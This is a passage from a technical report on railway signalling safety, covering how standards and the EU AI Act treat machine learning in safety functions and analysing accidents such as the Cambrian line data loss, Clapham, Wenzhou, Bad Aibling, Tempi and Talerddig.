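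Because ETCS intervenes at dangerous speeds, suppliers normally build this kind of ATO to Basic Integrity and don't have to show that it will never command too high a speed. In principle, a learned driving program could replace the existing one without changing the safety argument for ETCS, provided that it used the same interface and the brakes still performed as assumed in ETCS.

The EU specifications cover trains that still have a driver, though. ETCS doesn't detect a person or a fallen tree on the line, so the driver has to watch for them. On a driverless railway, equipment or fencing has to provide that protection, and the electronic functions involved need their own grades. The ATO's low grade is justified only for hazards that ETCS or the driver covers.

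Lefebvre Renard and colleagues use obstacle detection as an example of a job that railways do not currently give to AI, because a missed obstacle could kill people. When an AI drives under ETCS, a SIL 4 system can correct its mistakes, but an AI that detects obstacles on a driverless train may be the only system that can trigger a stop.

### What the standards say about AI

EN 50716 lists AI and machine learning in its table of techniques for software architecture and rates them "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4. It makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) described much the same position under the older EN 50128, which accepted AI only at SIL 0.

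This is weaker than a ban. A developer who uses machine learning at SIL 4 has to record the reasons, and the assessor may accept them. But no approved combination of methods includes machine learning, so the developer has to make the full case for using it.

CENELEC explains why that would be hard. Engineers can write the training program, and the software that runs the trained network, by conventional methods. The trained behaviour itself comes from data, so there is no chain of decisions linking it to the requirements. CENELEC lists four problems that it was not confident anyone could solve with techniques existing or under development in 2023:

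- The training data must include enough cases to make an unfamiliar situation sufficiently unlikely in service.
- Nobody can tell how much of the trained network's behaviour the tests have covered, and static analysis can't fill the gap.
- A network is useful because it generalises beyond its examples, which also makes it hard to confirm that it has learned the right function.
- It learns correlations instead of causes, so a tiny change to an image can completely change the classification.

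The amount of testing can't be the whole objection, since the rating is the same at SIL 1, where it is practical to accumulate enough failure-free hours. Hours of successful running don't show how a learned controller will behave in unfamiliar situations.

The same table recommends a technique called the safety bag at SIL 1 to 4. This is an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification, which ensures that the main computer's actions are safe but "not necessarily correct". A safety layer around a learned controller fits this description almost exactly. In 1991, Peter Klein described one such monitor, an expert system in an electronic interlocking called Elektra. Expert systems are a form of AI that applies explicit rules, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite this one as an example of a model that engineers can understand directly, unlike a neural network.

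CENELEC is revising its guidance. The draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (2026), went out for comment in April 2026. It adds advice on AI tools, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. According to EVS (2026), Estonia's standards body, the working group wanted to clarify that the table of architecture techniques does not strictly apply to support tools. CENELEC lists April 2027 as the publication date.

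This matters for projects like CLEARSY's, where Claude drafts rules for checking ETCS data. EN 50716 distinguishes tools that could put an error into the finished software from tools that could only fail to detect one. A checking rule is the second kind, as long as nobody uses it to generate the data. The amendment may make such work easier to justify, but it does not allow neural networks to perform SIL 4 functions.

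Cross-industry guidance is also at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report on AI in safety-related systems and contains no requirements that a supplier could certify against. It states that measures such as code coverage don't work for trained models, and suggests architectural safeguards and monitoring during operation.

TR 5469 also classifies uses of AI by how they relate to the safety function. One category covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, for example by making it act more often. Another covers AI that is separated and controlled well enough that it cannot affect the safety function. A learned dispatcher could easily belong in the first category even if it runs on a separate computer, because it decides which requests reach the interlocking and when. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS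 22440, was still under development when Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in September 2026.

### Where railways use AI now

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways currently apply AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, and they attribute this to strict standards and regulations. Their employer sells both AI and signalling, so it has an interest in clearer rules, but the research literature is consistent with their account. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) describes neural networks that find flat spots on wheels from vibration, detect electrical arcs and inspect rails. Even these systems, which help staff with maintenance, have seen limited practical adoption.

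The Alstom engineers compare the SIL bands with the accuracy of typical AI models, which they put at 80 to 99 per cent. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, while a hazard rate is the number of dangerous failures per hour, so comparing them requires a conversion. A camera system that makes one decision a second makes 3,600 an hour. To stay below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, it would have to make fewer than one dangerous error in 360 billion decisions. At 99 per cent accuracy, it makes 36 errors an hour. Many of those would be harmless or corrected a second later, but better training alone is unlikely to close a gap that large.

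They suggest several ways to build confidence. One is a robustness certificate, a guarantee that small disturbances to an input x won't change the model's output f(x):

if ‖δ‖ < c, then f(x + δ) = f(x)

Here δ is the disturbance and c is the size up to which the guarantee holds. The guarantee deals with tiny changes to an image, at least for that one input, but it doesn't show that the original output was right. If the model mistakes a person for a shadow, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake for every nearby image.

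Another approach is to define the conditions the model is meant to work in, such as a range of brightness, and to detect when it leaves them. The operator can then switch to a fallback or retrain the model. But a retrained model is slow and expensive to approve. EN 50716 requires an impact analysis for each change at SIL 3 and 4, and it is hard to tell which of a neural network's behaviours are unchanged after retraining.

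### Is a controller behind an interlocking a "safety component"?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including traceability and human oversight. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway applications to fall into this category. Whether a learned controller does depends largely on whether it is a safety component. The Act as passed defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

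A learned dispatcher behind an interlocking has no safety function in normal operation. Its failure can endanger people only if the interlocking fails to block a dangerous request, so whether the dispatcher legally counts as a safety component is largely an engineering question. The interlocking's safety case would be the best evidence that the dispatcher is not one.

The answer could differ from one function to another. Traffic management systems sometimes help launch a rescue, which is a safety task. If staff rely on the dispatcher's display when they authorise a train to pass a failed signal, an error on the display could contribute to a collision that the interlocking can no longer prevent.

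Most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly even to high-risk railway systems, because rail is among the sectors, along with aviation and cars, that the Act leaves to their own approval laws. The European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules for those sectors. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. For railways, the date when the requirements enter rail legislation matters more.

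The Act's list of high-risk uses directly includes AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An operator who puts a learned controller in a waterworks would therefore have a legal as well as an engineering reason to establish exactly which failures the separate protection system covers.

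## What happened when the safety system itself was wrong?

The signalling on the Cambrian line passed its independent safety assessment, then ran for more than six years with a fault that could erase speed restrictions while the control centre's display still showed them in place. Accident statistics give a rough measure of how rare such failures are.

### How rare these failures are

The European Union Agency for Railways (2024) counted 805 deaths on EU railways in 2022, excluding suicides. Most of the dead were trespassers, and about 31 per cent of the deaths happened at level crossings. Collisions and derailments accounted for 1.7 per cent, or about 14 deaths. Those 14 include deaths from all causes, such as driver error and broken rails, so signalling faults can explain only some of them. Faulty warnings could also account for a few of the level-crossing deaths.

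The agency's *Safety Overview 2023* (2023) puts the risk to passengers at about one death per 50 billion kilometres travelled, but one bad accident can still dominate the figures. In February 2023 an accident in Greece killed 57 people, about four times as many as died in all the EU's collisions and derailments the year before.

ORR's *Common Safety Indicators* (2026) ranks Britain's railways best in Europe for deaths and serious injuries per train-kilometre from 2020 to 2024, though only ninth for passengers. The collision at Talerddig in Wales in October 2024 was the first fatal one between trains in more than 25 years, according to *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). A second followed near Bedford in June 2026, when a train ran into the back of another and its driver died. Railnews' *Bedford crash train had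 passed red signal* (2026) reports that the moving train had passed a signal at stop, so early evidence suggests that the signal was correctly showing stop.

Counts of failures are less informative than counts of deaths. EU countries report about 11,500 accident precursors a year, which are incidents that could have led to an accident in other circumstances. Wrong-side signalling failures are one of six kinds, alongside broken rails, buckled track, broken wheels, broken axles and signals passed at stop. The EU agency warns that countries collect these data differently and that under-reporting is common. In Britain, a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport* gives 2,936 signal failures for 2023–24, but it doesn't separate wrong-side failures from those that only stopped traffic.

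A list of accidents makes signalling look more dangerous than it is, because investigators write reports only about failures. The cases below span more than 30 years and six railway systems, while EU trains alone ran more than 3.4 billion kilometres in 2021.

The low death toll can also mislead in the other direction, by understating the risk. It comes from mature equipment, and it excludes dangerous faults that happened not to hurt anyone, such as the Cambrian fault.

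### The Cambrian line, October 2017

The Cambrian lines, which run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast, became Britain's main-line pilot in 2011 for a form of ETCS that needs no trackside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its movement authority and speed limits by radio, and the driver reads both from a screen in the cab. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) reconstructs what went wrong with this system.

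Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force that autumn, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. Signallers at Machynlleth entered such restrictions on a terminal of a separate subsystem called GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre.

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the equipment on one train requested a piece of track that the train had already given up and the radio block centre had since assigned to another train. The software responded to conflicts like this by restarting. It issued no movement authorities while restarting, so three trains had to wait. Up to this point the system had failed safe, as its designers intended.

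But the restart also erased the temporary restrictions, which the radio block centre kept in volatile memory, so GEST had to send them again after every restart. The permanent speed limits and track layout were unaffected because they were in non-volatile memory.

GEST was designed to SIL 2, but the standards required SIL 4 for the speeds sent to trains. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, tried to compensate with a human check. After each restart, a signaller compared the restrictions on the GEST terminal with a printed list and, if they matched, clicked a button to put the radio block centre back into service. The terminal was meant to show the restrictions the radio block centre actually held, with green flags for those that matched the signallers' entries and red flags for those that did not.

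That night the radio block centre held no temporary restrictions, but all the flags were green and the button was active, so the signallers let the trains go.

The missing data and the green flags both occurred because the Operation thread in the GEST server's program had stopped. The program consisted of several threads, which are parts that run side by side. One thread communicated with the terminal and another with the radio block centre. The Operation thread carried data between them and checked that the restrictions matched.

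The other two threads still sent a message every half second to confirm that their links were working, so no alarm went off. Because the Operation thread had stopped, the radio block centre received no restrictions, and the terminal received no notice that they were missing. The terminal updated its display only when it received a change, so it kept showing the flags from before the restart.

RAIB concluded that a corrupted database had probably stopped the thread. In laboratory tests, the thread stopped when it compared two records of the same restriction whose identifiers no longer matched. RAIB couldn't confirm this because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the event log while trying to restore the service.

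When the system failed, the words "unknown exception" would have appeared briefly on a screen in the equipment room, where nobody normally works. After a normal restart, the flags disappear and come back one at a time, but after this failure they would all have come back at once. Nobody had told the signallers to look for this slight difference.

Passenger trains began running at 07:17 the next morning, and the first three drivers reported nothing unusual. At about 10:02 the fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault with the cab display. Nobody was hurt, but at that speed a person at the crossing would have had 6 seconds' warning instead of the intended 16.

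The drivers could have noticed earlier, since railway rules require them to read about temporary restrictions in a weekly notice. RAIB suggests that trust in the cab display may override what drivers remember from the notice. The restrictions had been introduced between 2014 and 2016 and were still temporary, although temporary restrictions should not normally last more than six months. If Network Rail had made them permanent, the system would have stored them in the memory that survives a restart.

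### Why the human check added so little

The specification allowed one dangerous failure of the trackside equipment per billion hours. The radio block centre was restarting itself 10 to 12 times a year, or about once every 800 hours. So the check had to ensure that the system lost its restrictions undetected in no more than about one restart in 1.25 million.

Suppose the automatic reload fails with probability p, and the signaller misses the failure with probability q. If the two are independent, the chance that trains run without their restrictions is

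P = p × q

If p and q are each one in 1,000 (invented figures), P is one in a million, which is close to the target. But when the Operation thread stops, the signaller sees green flags, so even one trained to look harder could not notice the failure. For this failure q is 1, so P equals p, or one in 1,000.

RAIB found that the radio block centre restarted in operating situations its programmers had not foreseen. If a new dispatching system, learned or not, produced such situations twice as often, the fault would have twice as many chances to cause harm, even if every request was valid.

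### Why the assessors missed it

The check could work only if the display got its data by a different path from the one that loaded the restrictions, but nobody wrote this down. Ansaldo engineers in France prepared the requirements, and a team in Spain wrote the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know the two paths had to be separate.

The hazard analysis came close to identifying the problem. It included a safety requirement that the terminal must always show data consistent with what the radio block centre sent, but the analysts did not notice that a single thread could defeat both this requirement and the upload. The test meant to confirm the requirement did not include anything that would have confirmed it, and Ansaldo could not produce a record of a theoretical analysis that did so instead.

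GEST also had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo instead based its safety argument on a version of GEST for a new French high-speed line, and assessed only the differences. Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor, raised this as an observation in its most serious category and asked for proof that someone had independently assessed the French version.

Ansaldo replied that its French client, the national railway SNCF, had not required a product safety case. Ansaldo sent SNCF's review of the whole French system instead. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed the observation.

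But Ansaldo was still changing the French design. On that line, track maintenance staff had the GEST terminals and signallers did not, so a check after every restart would have been inconvenient. Ansaldo therefore moved the French restrictions into non-volatile memory, which happened to remove the weakness, but only in France. Neither Lloyd's Register Rail nor Network Rail knew about the change, and Ansaldo thought the Cambrian line didn't need it because the signallers were checking the display.

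Network Rail also reviewed the documents and missed the problem. RAIB considers that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the requirements in enough detail. Another body certified the system against European rules, but it did not have to examine GEST closely because GEST fell outside the standard ETCS architecture. None of the organisations that looked at the system had traced the data from the radio block centre to the signaller's screen.

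A proof of the interlocking logic would not have caught the fault, because the interlocking worked correctly throughout and had no part in handling temporary restrictions. A proof of the GEST software might have caught it, because the hazard log already contained the property to prove, namely that the terminal shows a restriction as active only if the radio block centre holds it. A model checker would have found a counterexample quickly if the engineer's model allowed the Operation thread to stop. If the model assumed that every thread always runs, the property could have passed.

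RAIB made five recommendations, including a mandatory safety procedure for railways that buy this kind of software and a technical fix that would not depend on signallers. The fix was the French one. Stewart (2024), writing for the regulator ORR, reports that the Cambrian radio block centre has stored temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory since May 2022. Network Rail tested the new version, but the case for its integrity rests mainly on the supplier having followed the CENELEC standards. The original system had been assessed under earlier editions of the same standards, so much depends on how well people apply them.

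Simon French, then chief inspector at RAIB, drew a broader lesson: "Digital railways need to detect when they have failed". GEST's two link monitors showed that messages were flowing, but no monitor checked the thread that made those messages meaningful.

### Wires that did not match the plan

A loose wire led to the Clapham Junction collision of December 1988, which killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. A technician replacing the wire had connected the new one to a relay but left the old one attached at one end and pushed it aside. Two weeks later, other work disturbed the old wire and it touched its former terminal. Current then reached the relay whether or not a train was on the track ahead.

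Anthony Hidden's public inquiry, which reported in 1989, found that the technician had taken one day off in the previous 13 weeks and that nobody had independently counted the wires. A count would have shown one wire too many. Hidden made 93 recommendations, including stricter testing by people who had not done the work, limits on overtime and a national programme of automatic train protection. RAIB notes that the testing rules that followed are still in force.

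Wiring errors still happen. At Cardiff in 2016, the designers of a new layout left some redundant equipment off their drawings, and a passenger train was signalled over unsecured points. At London Waterloo in 2017, engineers added temporary wiring to get round a problem with a test and did not remove it. The interlocking no longer controlled one set of points, and a passenger train ran into a stationary engineering train at low speed. At Dalwhinnie in Scotland, staff replaced the machine that moves a set of points without removing some unwanted connections inside it, and a train derailed there nine months later.

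In October 2022, overnight track work at Wingfield in Derbyshire left two wires crossed, and a signal displayed its red and yellow lights incorrectly. RAIB recommended giving testers enough time to finish and a way to record each step. *Asset integrity*, from Britain's rail safety and standards body, RSSB, connects all four of these cases to Clapham. All four happened under rules written to prevent another Clapham. RAIB attributes them to people departing from procedures in which they had been assessed as competent, and warns that the industry loses knowledge of old accidents as staff retire.

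The accident near Balasore in the Indian state of Odisha had a similar cause but killed far more people, more than 290 in all. On 2 June 2023, the signals at Bahanaga Bazar station cleared the Coromandel Express to run through on the main line, but the points were set for a side track where a goods train was standing. The express hit the goods train at almost 130 km/h, and derailed coaches struck a third train coming the other way.

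India's Commissioner of Railway Safety traced the accident to alterations in the signalling circuits. Staff had changed the wiring some years earlier without correcting the labels. On the day of the accident, technicians were replacing the barrier at a nearby level crossing, and their connections gave the interlocking a false indication that the points were set for the main line. The Commissioner recommended checking circuit drawings and labels against the actual wiring, and having a separate team test every altered circuit before it goes back into service. The Commissioner also noted a similar wiring fault at another station in the area a year earlier, and concluded that proper action then could have prevented the accident.

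Proving the logic correct would not have prevented the accidents at Clapham or Balasore. At both, the logic was sound for the inputs it received, but the wiring delivered the wrong inputs. The proofs described earlier assume that the wiring matches the plan, and these accidents show that maintenance can make that assumption false. Someone therefore has to check the wiring against the plan again each time anyone opens the cabinet. Operators of a plant with a new safety layer would have to do the same whenever they replaced a sensor or rerouted a cable.

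### A train that disappeared

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train stopped near Fort Totten station to wait for the platform ahead to clear. The train behind was under automatic control and ran into it. Nine people died, including the driver of the second train.

Metro's signalling relied on track circuits that sent a coded signal through the rails. Near Fort Totten, an amplifier had begun to oscillate, and its stray signal reached the receiver through the equipment rack. The stray signal was similar enough to the normal one that the system registered the section as empty while a train was standing there.

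In 2010, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the circuit had been failing since maintenance five days before the collision. The system had repeatedly lost track of trains as they entered the section. Each received a command to stop while it was undetected, but it was moving fast enough to coast into the next section, where the system detected it again. The train that was hit had been travelling more slowly under manual control, and it stopped with its whole length inside the faulty circuit.

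The protection system then set a limit of 55 mph (89 km/h) for the second train, and the automatic driving system kept to it, as designed. The driver saw the stationary train and applied the emergency brake, but too late. The driving and protection functions were separate, but both depended on the same track circuit. A better automatic driving system, learned or otherwise, would not have prevented the collision if it still took its speed limit from that circuit.

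Proving the interlocking logic correct would again not have revealed the fault, because the proof would have depended on the assumption that train detection was correct. Vu and colleagues made that assumption in Denmark, though for axle counters, which don't fail in this way.

Metro had a warning in 2005, when two near-collisions under the Potomac River exposed the same kind of failure. Its engineers developed a test that could detect such failures, but the NTSB concluded that Metro never made the test routine across the network. The NTSB recommended removing the faulty type of module and having a computer continuously check the track data for trains that disappear.

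Following that second recommendation requires no knowledge of electronics. A train can't vanish between two stations, so if a section becomes empty and no neighbouring section becomes occupied, something is wrong with the detection. A safety layer in another industry could apply similar checks. The water level in a tank, for example, can't fall by a metre in a second, so the layer could reject a reading that shows such a fall, whatever caused the error.

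### Old data after a fault

The train collision near Wenzhou in eastern China on 23 July 2011 started when lightning blew a fuse in the signalling equipment at Wenzhou South station. The fuse was in the unit that collected information about which sections of track were occupied. The computer kept using the last information it had received, which showed the section ahead as empty.

Lightning also damaged a track circuit on the line. The circuit sent an abnormal code to high-speed train D3115, and the train's onboard protection stopped it. After several attempts, the driver got it moving again slowly. The signalling system still showed the section as empty, so the following train, D301, received permission to proceed. It hit D3115 at 99 km/h, and several coaches fell from a viaduct. The official toll was 40 dead and 172 injured.

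In a report published that December, Chinese government investigators blamed serious design flaws in the equipment and the railway ministry's failure to check it adequately before letting it into service. They also criticised how staff handled the emergency, and held 54 officials responsible. Their recommendations included tighter control of equipment development and stricter approval of new equipment.

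The failure breaks the basic rule of fail-safe design. A simple track circuit can't keep registering as empty after it loses its current, because its relay doesn't store earlier states. A computer stores earlier readings, and an old "empty" looks the same as a new one unless the designers give each reading an expiry time. The terminal at Machynlleth had this weakness too, since it still showed green flags from before the restart.

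A proof that the interlocking never clears a signal into a section registered as occupied would have missed the flaw, because the section was registered as empty. A slightly wider proof would very likely have caught it. That proof would also require the interlocking to treat a section as occupied whenever its reading is older than some fixed limit. An engineer could add the loss of input as one more update to a model like the toy junction, and the proof would fail at once on equipment that kept the old value. The Fort Totten failure is harder to catch, because its false readings were always recent.

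### A protection that switched off

In 2017 Singapore was replacing the signalling on its East West Line, and for a time the old and new systems had to work together. On 15 November a train stopped at Joo Koon station and a second stopped behind it. The second train then moved forward and hit the first at about 16 km/h, injuring 38 people.

Singapore's Land Transport Authority explained the cause within days. The first train had left the depot with a software feature that kept other trains out of a protected zone around it. The train lost this protection when it passed a trackside circuit that engineers had not yet modified to work with the new software. The system then treated the six-car train as if it had three cars, and calculated a gap of 36 metres to the train behind when the real gap was under 11 metres.

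The authority stopped running trains between Joo Koon and the next station for several months to keep the old and new systems on separate sections of the line until engineers had converted all of it. Thales, the supplier, apologised and promised to prevent a repeat.

The rule for keeping trains apart was correct, but it used a false train length, so proving the rule would not have helped. The Danish proof similarly assumes that every train is in one piece. A proof of the whole system, like the one CLEARSY did in New York, might have helped, because somebody would have had to list what could remove a train's protection and show that nothing on the line would do so by accident. The list would have had to cover equipment from both the old and new systems. Upgrades are risky because each system can be safe by itself, but the combination exists for only a few months and gets the least study.

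### The standby computer

Hong Kong's metro operator, MTR, was testing new signalling on the Tsuen Wan line in the early hours of 18 March 2019 when two trains collided at a crossover outside Central station. The trains carried no passengers, and both drivers went to hospital.

The new system had three computers for each zone. One ran the railway, a second was ready to take over immediately, and a third stood by in case the other two failed. MTR was rehearsing a switch to the third. To keep two trains from using the crossover together, a computer needed data describing the conflict. The third computer did not copy this data from the other two, since copying everything could also copy a fault. It was supposed to create the data itself when it took over, but a programming error prevented that, and it allowed both trains onto the crossover.

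Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department investigated and found that the contractor had introduced the error while changing the software. The contractor had not properly assessed the risks of adding a third computer or thoroughly simulated this changeover before the test with real trains. The department called for a correction to the program, better quality control of the contractor's software, more simulation and a stronger role for independent assessors.

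This is the only one of these cases in which the interlocking function itself lost a rule, and the one a formal proof had the best chance of catching. An ordinary proof by induction might still have missed the error if its model had only one computer, because that model would start only once, with the conflict data already loaded. In the real system, the third computer's takeover was a second start, with trains already moving.

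The remedy is to treat the takeover as another update and prove that the invariant holds after it. In the toy junction, a standby that took over with both locks off while signal A was clear would break the statement "if signal A is clear, lock A is on", so the proof would fail. The same applies to restarts such as the one at Machynlleth. For a safety layer around a learned controller, the proof would have to cover every restart, changeover and data reload, because the layer can lose its rules at any of them.

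MTR found the error because it tested a situation that would rarely arise in service. Without that test, the fault could have stayed hidden until both other computers failed while a train was carrying passengers.

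## What happened when the safety system was bypassed or its assumptions failed?

An interlocking can work as designed and still not prevent a collision if someone overrides it. At Bad Aibling in Germany, the interlocking blocked a train from entering a single track that another train was already using, but the signaller sent the train anyway and the two collided.

### The override at Bad Aibling

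On 9 February 2016, two regional trains collided head-on. The official report, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), puts the collision at 06:47, between Bad Aibling and the neighbouring station of Kolbermoor. Twelve people died and 90 were injured, according to Grippenkoven, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues in *Maßnahmen gegen menschliche Fehler im Bahnbetrieb*, a study of preventing human error on railways.

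The signaller had already set the route for the train from Kolbermoor when the other train was due to leave Bad Aibling. According to System Bahn, a German website on railway operation, the exit signal at Bad Aibling would not clear because the interlocking had locked the track for the oncoming train. The signaller, who had been playing a game on a phone, did not realise this and switched on the substitute signal. This gave the driver a valid instruction to go, and the driver obeyed it.

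*Das Ersatzsignal* (Pachl, 2018) describes the substitute signal as a traditional German device that replaces a formal order to pass a signal at stop. It lets the signaller permit a movement during a fault, but it bypasses every technical safeguard. The signaller must personally check that the path is safe and clear of other trains, and no equipment verifies this.

Every interlocking needs an override because its equipment fails safe. When a track circuit fails, the signals leading to it will not clear until somebody repairs the circuit. Without an override, one blown fuse could hold a full train in a tunnel for hours, or keep the repair crew from reaching the fault.

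Railways guard the override mainly with procedures. The signaller has to check what the interlocking normally checks. On German interlockings, a counter advances each time someone uses the substitute signal, and the signaller has to record the reason. The counter helps managers review overrides afterwards but doesn't stop a train. Many railways also require the driver to go slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track. The German substitute signal did not require this, so the only real protection at Bad Aibling was the signaller's own check.

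When a signal will not clear, the signaller has to work out whether equipment has failed and the track is free, or the equipment is working and a train is in the way. If faults cause 99 out of 100 such cases, a signaller who always assumes a fault will be right 99 times and will send one train towards another on the hundredth. Less reliable equipment makes the assumption right more often, and so more tempting, but it is just as deadly when a train is there.

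The interlock would have blocked a learned dispatcher just as it blocked the signaller. Its protection depends on who can operate the override, so a learned controller must have no access to that override.

### Working by hand at Tempi

The Greek train collision of February 2023 killed 57 people on a line where staff had worked for years without much of the intended equipment. EODASAAM's *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025) gives the findings of Greece's investigation body for air and rail accidents. Passenger train IC-62 left Larissa for Thessaloniki at 23:05, 48 minutes late, with 352 people on board. At almost the same time, a freight train left Neoi Poroi in the opposite direction. The line has two tracks, but both trains were on the same one, and they collided shortly after 23:18.

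The station master at Larissa could have set the passenger train's route automatically, which would have put all the points in the right position. According to Railway Gazette, the investigators found that the station master instead ordered manual operation and forgot one set of points, which was the immediate cause of the accident.

The trains then ran towards each other for about 13 minutes. Neither remote traffic control nor ETCS was working on that stretch. Remote traffic control could have shown a dispatcher that both trains were on the same track, and ETCS could have stopped them.

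EODASAAM also looked beyond the station master's mistake and made 17 recommendations. To Vima's *What caused the Tempi train collision* reports its finding that construction work and broken equipment kept changing which track drivers used and which procedures applied, and that the train operator gave them no continuing training for this. A driver on an unexpected track therefore had little reason to find it odd.

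Until January 2023, Greece also had no working independent body to investigate rail accidents. The operators investigated their own, and concentrated on individual mistakes.

Degraded mode is meant to cover the time between a failure and its repair. A manual procedure may be safe enough when staff use it for an hour a month. At Tempi, the manual procedure had become the main protection for every train, so one forgotten set of points was enough to cause a collision.

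### When the brakes cannot grip

The next two accidents happened because the rails were slippery. The stopping-distance formula shows how much this matters. A train at 40 m/s (144 km/h), with a reaction time of 2 seconds, needs 1,080 m to stop at an assumed deceleration of 0.8 m/s², but 2,080 m if it can manage only 0.4. ATP therefore brakes at the moment it was designed to, and the train still overruns by 1,000 m. Its speed as it passes the end of its authority is

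√(40² − 2 × 0.4 × 1,000) ≈ 28 m/s

or about 102 km/h, so it has lost less than a third of its speed. An overlap of 180 m, the normal length in Britain, would hardly help. The train would still be doing 92 km/h at the far end.

RAIB's *Collision between passenger trains at Salisbury Tunnel Junction, Wiltshire* (2023) describes a 2021 accident in which a train slid past a red signal and into the side of another train. The signal was correctly protecting the junction. The driver started braking about 1,560 m before it, at 138 km/h. He had planned to brake earlier, at a fallen tree, but did not see it in the dark.

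Even so, steady braking at 0.47 m/s² would have stopped the train at the signal, and trains of this type can normally brake at nearly twice that rate. But passing wheels had crushed leaves into a slippery film on the rails, and drizzle had just made it more slippery. The recorded speeds imply an average deceleration of only about 0.27 m/s². The train hit the other train 200 m beyond the signal, at about 84 km/h, and 14 people went to hospital. Less than a minute earlier, a train had crossed the junction in the opposite direction, and a collision with that one could have been far worse.

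The line had the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), an older British system that checks a train's speed at certain points. TPWS detected that the train was going too fast and commanded the emergency brake, but this had no effect because the driver had already applied it.

Network Rail's software for rating the risk of overruns assumed good grip. It added the same allowance for autumn at every signal, whatever the local conditions. The signal at Salisbury scored too low to trigger a more detailed assessment, which would have considered known slippery areas.

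**Talerddig, 2024.** Three years after the Salisbury collision, a train slid past its stopping point and hit another train on the Cambrian line, where the speed restrictions had disappeared in 2017. Unlike the line at Salisbury, this one had ETCS, which supervises a train's speed continuously. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) explains why ETCS did not prevent the collision.

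On the evening of 21 October, a westbound train was due to wait in a passing loop while an eastbound train went by. ETCS applied the full service brake when the westbound train was about 640 m from its stopping point and travelling at 91 km/h. About six seconds later it commanded the emergency brake, which on these trains is no stronger. A deceleration of 0.5 m/s² would have stopped the train in time, and on good rails it could achieve 0.88 m/s², but in the loop it managed only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s².

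The train passed its stopping point at 54 km/h and ran out of the loop onto a downhill slope of 1 in 56, where gravity accelerates a train by g/56, or about 0.18 m/s². The rails there were even more slippery, and the brakes could at most cancel out this acceleration, so the train could not slow down. It continued at a roughly constant speed and hit the eastbound train about 1,080 m beyond its stopping point, and one passenger died. This distance matches the stopping distance calculated above only by coincidence.

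### What the Talerddig design took for granted

The overlap beyond the stopping point was 81 m instead of the normal 180 m. In 2009 the project had obtained an exemption from the standard, on the grounds that ETCS would prevent a train from running any further. A seven-page risk assessment covered the whole Cambrian line without considering any particular location. It gave a maximum rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for a train exceeding its permitted speed or distance. That rate is plausible for faults in the supervising equipment, but it does not account for how often trains slide on wet leaves in October.

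A 180 m overlap would probably not have been enough either. At the braking rates it achieved in the loop, the train needed roughly 290 to 390 m to stop from 54 km/h. But an assessment of this particular loop would have had to consider the slope, the slippery rails and the single track beyond. RAIB thinks such an assessment might have led Network Rail to lengthen the overlap or slow trains down before they reached the loop. From 1968 to 1986, the loop also had trap points at that end, which deliberately derail a train that overruns. Railways now rarely accept trap points on passenger lines because of the danger to the people on board.

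The train also depended on sand, which it drops in front of the wheels to improve grip. The automatic sander did not work that evening, probably because of electrical faults. Staff had tested it the day before by pressing a button, and sand had come out, but the button used a separate circuit that bypassed the faulty parts. RAIB's simulations indicate that a working sander would have prevented the accident.

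The signalling designers had assumed that trains would brake predictably, but the trains needed sand to do so on an ordinary autumn morning. RAIB found no evidence that any of the companies involved had recognised how much the ETCS design relied on the sanders.

After the brakes failed to stop the train, only the staff could do anything more. The driver had a separate emergency sander, but did not think of using it and did not remember any training on it. If the driver had used it when ETCS commanded the emergency brake, the train would have stopped just past the intended point. Instead, the driver made an ordinary call to the signaller and spoke calmly. The signaller did not realise that the train was still moving, and told the eastbound driver to continue to the next stopping point. Stopping the eastbound train would not have prevented the collision, but might have made it less violent.

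If ETCS always assumed poor grip, trains would have to slow down earlier. With 500 m left to stop, assuming a deceleration of 0.4 m/s² instead of 0.8 lowers the permitted speed from 96 km/h to 69. In its design document, Network Rail rejected allowing for every level of grip as "overly conservative" in normal operation, and left drivers to adapt in very poor conditions.

A less restrictive option is to lower the assumed deceleration only when the rails are slippery. ETCS has a function for sending this change to trains, but the Department for Transport agreed that the Cambrian pilot did not need it. Well before ETCS trains entered service on the line, ORR had asked how they would cope with low grip, and in 2007 RAIB had recommended a review of the ETCS assumptions about it.

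A learned driving system would have had the same trouble stopping on those rails. It might have done better by braking earlier in bad weather, but ETCS would not have required it to, so the safety case could not have relied on early braking.

### The curve at Santiago de Compostela

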